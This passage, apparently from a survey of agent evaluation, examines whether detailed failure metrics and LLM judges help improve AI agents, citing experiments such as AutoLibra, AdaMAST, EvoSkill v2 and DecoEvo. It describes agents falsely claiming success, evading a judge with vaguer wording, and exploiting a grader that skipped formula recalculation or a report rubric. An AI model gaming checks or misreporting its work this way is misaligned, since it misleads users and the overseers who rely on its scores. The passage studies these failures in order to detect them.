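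3. Repeat the induction on several samples of the 30 tasks, and match the resulting metrics by the runs they flag. Treat metrics that appear only once as provisional, but keep any that describe a rare and serious harm.
4. Replace names and examples that belong to one run, then check whether the judge still agrees with people. Restore a detail if the metric needs it to identify the right behaviour.
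5. Test whether the ratings are predictable without the runs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains classifiers to predict a judge's verdict from the rubric text alone, without the response. For agents, the classifier could also see the task description. If it predicts the ratings almost as well as a judge that reads the runs, the metric may mostly reflect which tasks are hard.
6. Choose a metric set using the second group of tasks, then freeze its definitions, examples, thresholds and judge.
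7. Score the frozen set once on the final tasks. Report coverage and agreement with human labels for each metric, along with the number of runs where it applied. Score a general list such as MAST and a list from an unrelated domain on the same runs. If the unrelated list does equally well, the test can't show that the local metrics are useful.
8. Test new agents and new domains separately, with the metrics unchanged. If they need new thresholds, fit these on one part of the new data and test on another.
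9. For each later version of the agent, have people label a small fresh sample that includes successful runs. Record faults that no metric covers, and insert known faults into copies of some runs to test metrics that have stopped flagging anything.

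## What happens when agents are improved against detailed metrics?

Developers usually measure an agent to improve it, and a detailed metric can show them what to change. But once a developer has changed the agent to raise a metric, a higher score is weaker evidence that the agent got better. In most of the experiments below, the underlying model stays the same, and a person or another language model rewrites the agent's instructions. Researchers call a reusable set of such instructions a skill.

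### Why detail can guide a repair

Agent B, from the first section, fails 40 of its 100 tasks and falsely claims success in 29 of them. A model that is given only the list of failed runs has to guess what to change. If those 29 runs are also labelled "claims success falsely", the model can write an instruction to check the record before reporting, then measure whether the label appears less often.

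*EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) tested how much extra detail helps by running three methods that write skills for agents, once with detailed feedback and once with only a pass or fail for each training attempt. The table shows how many held-out attempts the agents then passed.

| Task and method | No skill | Pass or fail only | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, of 312: SkillBoost | 81 | 85 | 101 |
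| Spreadsheets, of 312: SkillOpt | 81 | 107 | 102 |
| Spreadsheets, of 312: EvoSkill v2 | 81 | 105 | 126 |
| Banking service, of 93: SkillBoost | 26 | 23 | 36 |
| Banking service, of 93: SkillOpt | 26 | 37 | 43 |
| Banking service, of 93: EvoSkill v2 | 26 | 41 | 48 |

Detailed feedback helped in five of the six comparisons, and the difference in the sixth was small. However, the detailed feedback included correct answers, such as the value a wrong cell should have contained. A behavioural metric such as "claims success falsely" provides much less information, so the gains from it could be smaller.

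*Autorubric* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of detailed metrics. An LLM judge graded an agent's written reviews against a rubric, and another model used the failed criteria to revise the agent's vague instructions. The reviews' average score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, as graded by a second judge that had not supplied the feedback. Reviews written with instructions refined by experts scored 0.78.

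Detailed feedback can't guide a repair if it leaves out the fault. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a system that rewrote an agent's tools and instructions using measures of the agent's process. The system improved some of those measures, but these gains had little effect on the final score. One agent submitted several drafts of a plan instead of one in 25.5% of cases before the changes and 25.0% after. The benchmark's scorer detected this fault, but the feedback didn't include it. A first attempt to add the missing information produced no clear gain.

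### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law, the general version, is that a measure becomes less reliable when people try to raise it. A metric may track quality well across an agent's ordinary runs, but a system that searches for ways to improve the metric can find changes that don't improve quality.

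Suppose a developer tries to reduce Agent B's false claims. In this hypothetical table, three different changes reduce the number of flagged runs equally.

| Change to Agent B | False claims flagged | Customers misled | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 29 | 60 |
| Check the record and retry before reporting | 3 | 3 | 80 |
| Use vaguer wording that the judge doesn't flag | 3 | 29 | 60 |
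| Pass every difficult request to a person | 3 | 3 | 45 |

Only the first change is a real improvement. The vaguer wording misleads just as many customers, and passing on difficult requests avoids false claims by doing less of the work. A developer who also tracked the success rate would notice the problem with the last change, but someone would have to read the runs to notice the problem with the vaguer wording.

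Success rates can fail in the same way. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 found that a spreadsheet benchmark compared the values stored in a workbook without recalculating the formulas. The system then wrote a skill telling the agent to repair formula text but never recalculate the formulas. Huang and colleagues fixed the grader before running the experiments above.

The harder agents optimize for a metric, the more they can overfit to it. This happened in *The Little Scientist* (2026), where agents repeatedly revised their work to raise a quick approximate score. On the full evaluation, the best result from repeated revision scored 0.874, compared with 0.876 for the best of many independent first attempts.

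LLM judges create the same risk more slowly. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that when developers use similar judges both within their systems and to evaluate them, the systems drift towards outputs that those judges recognise. A judge that agreed well with people on last year's outputs may agree less well on this year's, so people need to check it again in each round of evaluation.

### AutoLibra's game experiment

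Zhu and colleagues tested whether metrics derived from people's comments can improve an agent that plays Baba-Is-AI, a game in which players change the rules by pushing words. In one level, the agent must change "baba is you" to "door is you" so that it controls a door on the far side of a wall. It must then form the rule "ball is win" and move the door to the ball.

The experiment had three stages and used six of the benchmark's 40 tasks. Before each stage, people commented on three runs of each task. *AutoLibra* turned the comments into five metrics in the first stage, five more in the second and one more in the third. Within each stage, a language model repeatedly received one new run of each task, rated on the metrics, and rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the ratings.

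The success rate on all 40 tasks rose by about 20%, although nobody had optimised for it directly. The agent first learned to account for the edges of the map when forming rules, and later to form winning conditions and rules that change which object it controls. In the third stage, performance dipped as the agent began to overthink.

The dip could be an example of Goodhart's law if the prompt had come to reward visible reasoning about the rules more than finishing the level. But Zhu and colleagues describe the metric scores using running maximums and cumulative averages. A running maximum can't fall, and a cumulative average responds slowly to new results, so neither shows clearly whether the metrics kept rising while success fell. The dip could also be partly noise, since a single pass over 40 tasks has a standard error of about eight percentage points at these success rates.

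The design leaves several other explanations open:

- **No comparison target.** The main experiment has no matching agent that was optimised for success rate, or whose prompt a model rewrote using the original comments. Repeatedly rewriting the prompt might have helped without any metrics.
- **Training tasks in the results.** The six training tasks make up 15% of the 40. Going from failing all six to solving them all would add 15 percentage points, even with no progress elsewhere.
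- **One model in every role.** Gemini 2.5 Flash played the game, induced and applied the metrics, and rewrote the prompt. It could have missed the same faults in each role.
- **New comments at every stage.** Later gains may come from the extra human advice, whether or not turning it into metrics helped.

An earlier version of the experiment partly addresses the concern about training tasks. Two of the researchers rewrote a GPT-4o agent's prompt by hand using induced metrics, and success also improved on the 34 tasks they hadn't used.

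The 2025 preprint claimed that induced metrics were better targets for rewriting prompts than success rate, but the published version says only that they are effective targets. In a web-task experiment in the preprint, the researchers also trained an agent on its own highest-scoring runs. Choosing runs by the induced metrics raised success from 34.8% to 39.7%, while choosing them by an LLM judge's verdict on whether the goal was met brought no significant gain. The judge's verdict isn't the same as the benchmark's own check, however, and the published paper's main text leaves this comparison out. The average metric score rose from 45.9% to 69.9%, so a developer who looked only at the metrics would have greatly overestimated the improvement in success.

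### AdaMAST's codes as feedback for a search

Cemri and colleagues compared AdaMAST's failure codes with free-text feedback, a comparison that *AutoLibra*'s experiment lacks. They used a search program that repeatedly rewrites an agent system's code and keeps promising versions. The program received either a language model's free-text critique of failed runs or AdaMAST's failure codes with quoted evidence. The table shows accuracy after the search.

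| Benchmark | Questions | Before search | Free-text critique | AdaMAST codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS, programming | 132 | 20.8% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench, mathematics | 655 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 40 | 21.3% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA, mathematics | 30 | 39.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 30 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 91.7% |

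The codes did better on all five benchmarks. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good, the same kind would do better on all five only one time in 16 (2 × 0.5⁵). This is fairly good evidence that the codes help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. On the three smallest benchmarks, the gains are between one and three questions, averaged over two to five searches. In the wrong-domain experiment described earlier, AdaMAST's matched codes scored 37.8% on a set of 40 science and engineering questions, compared with 42.5% here. Differences between experiments may therefore be almost as large as the benefit.

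OlympiadBench gives the most precise estimate for the finished systems because it has 655 held-out questions. The four-point lead over free text is probably too large to come from the choice of questions alone. But each condition had only one search, and another search with the same feedback could have found a better or worse system.

OlympiadBench is also the only one of the five on which Cemri and colleagues tried MAST's fixed list. The list scored 89.5%, between the scores for free text and AdaMAST. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, a 2.4-point gap between MAST and AdaMAST would occur by chance about 13% of the time. A test that paired the answers to each question could be more sensitive.

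The search record shows how a code can lead to a repair. In one version of the system, the judge found that the coordinator was combining conflicting answers badly. Until then, the verifier had only accepted or rejected answers. The next successful version used the verifier's verdict to adjust each answer's score, and the system's own score on development questions rose from 0.50 to 0.55.

An earlier jump, from 0.40 to 0.50, is less convincing. Three codes preceded it, including one for not following instructions and one for missing edge cases. But the first appeared in every iteration that the judge examined in the middle of the search, and the second in 94% of them, so it is not surprising that both appeared before a successful change.

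### Checklists during and after a run

AdaMAST's codes can also guide an agent while it works. At set checkpoints, the agent checks its recent steps against the codes and tries to repair any fault it finds. After three failed repairs, it must report the remaining problem. Cemri and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 bug-fixing tasks.

| Feedback during the run | SWE-agent, one pass | Claude Code, three passes |
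|---|---|---|
| None added | 50% | 64.0% |
| Free-text reflection | 60% | Not tested |
| MAST's fixed list | 68% | 67.3% |
| AdaMAST's codes | 70% | 70.7% |

For SWE-agent, AdaMAST's lead over MAST is one task, 35 against 34. For Claude Code it is five runs out of 150, and those runs are three attempts at the same 50 tasks. The lead over free-text reflection, five tasks out of 50, could also easily be chance. AdaMAST had another advantage over MAST, because it derived its codes for SWE-agent from runs on the same benchmark. The results suggest that reflecting with a list of failures helps, but provide little evidence that the list has to be made for each agent.

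The third use is choosing among five finished attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, as the previous section describes. The agent doesn't change, so any gain comes from better selection. Attempts chosen with AdaMAST succeeded 8 to 15 percentage points more often than an average attempt. They solved only one to four more tasks than attempts chosen with MAST's list, depending on the agent. This lead was smallest for ForgeCode, where the attempts chosen with AdaMAST already matched the best possible result of 89.9%.

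AdaMAST's selector had a less consistent lead over a general LLM verifier, beating it by 11.2 points on Claude Code's attempts but by only 1.8 on Terminus-2's, where the verifier also beat MAST. Codes from unrelated subjects worked about as well in this test, so the selection system may matter more than the particular codes.

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether it helps to divide the codes into system, role and domain failures. Averaged over three runs, scores with the three-part taxonomy were 3.3 points higher than with a flat list on TheoremQA and 1.7 points higher on MMLU-Pro. Neither difference was conclusive, and each amounts to about one question or less. A developer could therefore use a flat list without expecting to lose much.

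A long list can even make a reviewer less accurate. In another experiment, language models used a taxonomy as background when predicting whether runs had succeeded. Their accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points when they had to go through the taxonomy's codes one by one before deciding, because they predicted failure too often. An agent that works through such a list during a run might "repair" work that was already correct.

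### Improving the metrics along with the agent

As an agent improves, a fixed metric can stop detecting its remaining faults. Updating the metric solves this but makes it harder to tell whether the agent got better or the test got easier.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, describe Double Ratchet, a method for tasks that have no reliable metric at the start. One loop writes and revises the agent's skills. The other builds a metric by combining small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw. The search for a metric uses three sources of evidence:

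1. It favours metrics that agree with a set of ten reference items.
2. It uses agreement across many unlabelled outputs to discourage metrics that fit only those ten items.
3. It checks the metric against separate reference items that the search never reads.

Ten items are too few to use alone, because a poor metric can get them all right by luck. Suppose the search tries 100 poor metrics, each with a 70% chance of being right about any item. Each metric has a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, chance of getting all ten right. If their errors were independent, at least one of the 100 would get a perfect score about 94% of the time. The researchers may be able to catch such a metric by using the separate items.

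Because there was no existing metric to beat, Zhang and colleagues compared the improvement in the agent with what the same skill loop achieved using correct answers or the best available rubric:

share retained = gain with the evolved metric / gain with the trusted metric

Across programming, database queries and report writing, the share ranged from 88% to 110% on held-out tasks. For example, if the trusted metric raised success from 50% to 60%, a share of 88% would mean reaching 58.8%. A share above 100% may reflect a luckier run of the skill loop rather than an evolved metric that is more accurate than the correct answers.

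Without the protections based on reference items, the metric no longer measured anything useful. Even with them, the evolved skills exploited the rubric for reports. A separate judge noticed the problem, and the researchers fixed it by adding a detector. The final check still relied on an LLM judge, different from the first, which preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

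*DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger that rubrics become easier as they change. Suppose a medical answer meets three of four equally weighted criteria and scores 75% because it omits a warning about drug interactions. If the next version of the rubric drops the criterion about warnings, the same answer scores 100%. A system that keeps whichever rubric gives the higher score would therefore keep the worse rubric.

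DecoEvo therefore uses two audits, rather than the agent's average score, to decide whether to change its instructions for writing rubrics. In the first, a model reads a question and its rubric, without any answers, and looks for missing requirements. In the second, a model compares two answers with nearly equal scores and picks the better one before it sees the rubric, then explains what the rubric missed. DecoEvo accepts a change only if it improves at least one audit on held-out questions and doesn't noticeably worsen the other.

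The table shows results for GPT-4o on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The last column shows how well the generated criteria match the official ones, which DecoEvo has no access to during optimisation.

| Method | Official score | Match with official criteria (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 40.9 | Not applicable |
| Rubric-writing instructions stay fixed | 41.7 | 44.6% |
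| Changes chosen by the agent's score | 40.3 | 38.3% |
| DecoEvo | 45.3 | 56.9% |

When the agent's score decided which rubric changes to keep, the official score peaked and then declined, while the internal score was still 89.1 out of 100 at the end. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, and running the official test at any point would have revealed it. Choosing rubric changes this way did worse than fixed instructions in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five benchmarks. DecoEvo did best in all 15, and the fixed-instruction method still did worse than DecoEvo when given a similar amount of computing.

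The experiment tested answers rather than agent trajectories. One model filled every role during optimisation, so the auditors could share the answer writer's blind spots. But the safeguard should also suit agents, because it requires a reason other than the agent's higher score for changing a metric.

### Repairs that fit only the training tasks

A good metric can still lead to a bad repair. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested six existing ways of writing skills on six benchmarks. They used the same model and agent throughout, and kept the test tasks hidden until each method had chosen its final skill. They define:

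retention = gain on test tasks − gain on training tasks

Both gains are measured relative to an agent with no skill, which accounts for differences in difficulty between the two sets of tasks. Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved performance on the training tasks. Five of these kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. Retention ranged from +3.4 to −15.0 percentage points. Ten of the 36 skills made the agent perform worse on the test tasks than it did with no skill.

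Two edits from the same run show how this happens. The first added general checks, such as verifying the number of rows and columns. It raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. The second extended a rule about creating summary files from tasks that require them to every task. It raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the test score by 5. A developer who looked only at the training scores would have preferred the second edit.

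Reading an edit isn't a reliable way to predict its effect. An LLM judge predicted that both edits would do harm. It was much better at ranking finished skills, and its rankings matched the test results in 108 of 126 pairs. Piao and colleagues therefore recommend keeping an edit only after running it. Test results can mislead too. Huang and colleagues found that existing methods rejected edits over differences of one or two tasks, which another set of attempts could have reversed.

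The count of five in 21 probably makes overfitting look more common than it is. The test sets contain 17 to 40 tasks, so one task changes the score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. Even if every skill worked equally well on both sets, roughly half would show some loss by chance. That share is higher among skills selected for improving in training, because some of them improved by luck. The ten skills that did worse than no skill are harder to attribute to chance, though some of those differences are also small.

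The study shows that a repair can overfit even when the feedback correctly identifies a failure. For example, a metric for false claims could work on every kind of request, while the repair tells the agent to check only the bookings database. False claims about refunds would then be as common as before, and the metric would correctly show this. Because the study tests skills rather than metrics, it doesn't show that 16 of 21 detailed metrics would fail on new tasks. It also doesn't show that optimising for a detailed metric causes more overfitting than optimising for success rate, since it didn't compare the two.

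To find out what went wrong, an evaluator can freeze the metric, run the old and new agents on held-out tasks, and have people label a sample of the runs.

| Result after the repair | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The metric improves on training tasks but not on held-out ones | The repair fits only the training tasks |
| The metric improves on held-out tasks, but people find the fault as often as before | The agent now shows the fault in a form that the judge misses |
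| People confirm that the fault is rarer, but success doesn't improve | The fault wasn't causing many failures, or the repair caused new ones |
| People find the fault less often, but the metric doesn't improve | The metric doesn't fit the new agent's runs |

None of these experiments directly tests whether induced metrics are better targets than success rate. Such a test would keep the agent, the number of training runs and the rewriting model the same and vary only the feedback: success or failure alone, people's original comments, a fixed list such as MAST, or induced metrics. Each condition would need several independent repeats, because a single lucky rewrite could decide the result. Evaluators would compare success on held-out tasks and have people check for harmful faults that no metric in the experiment covers.
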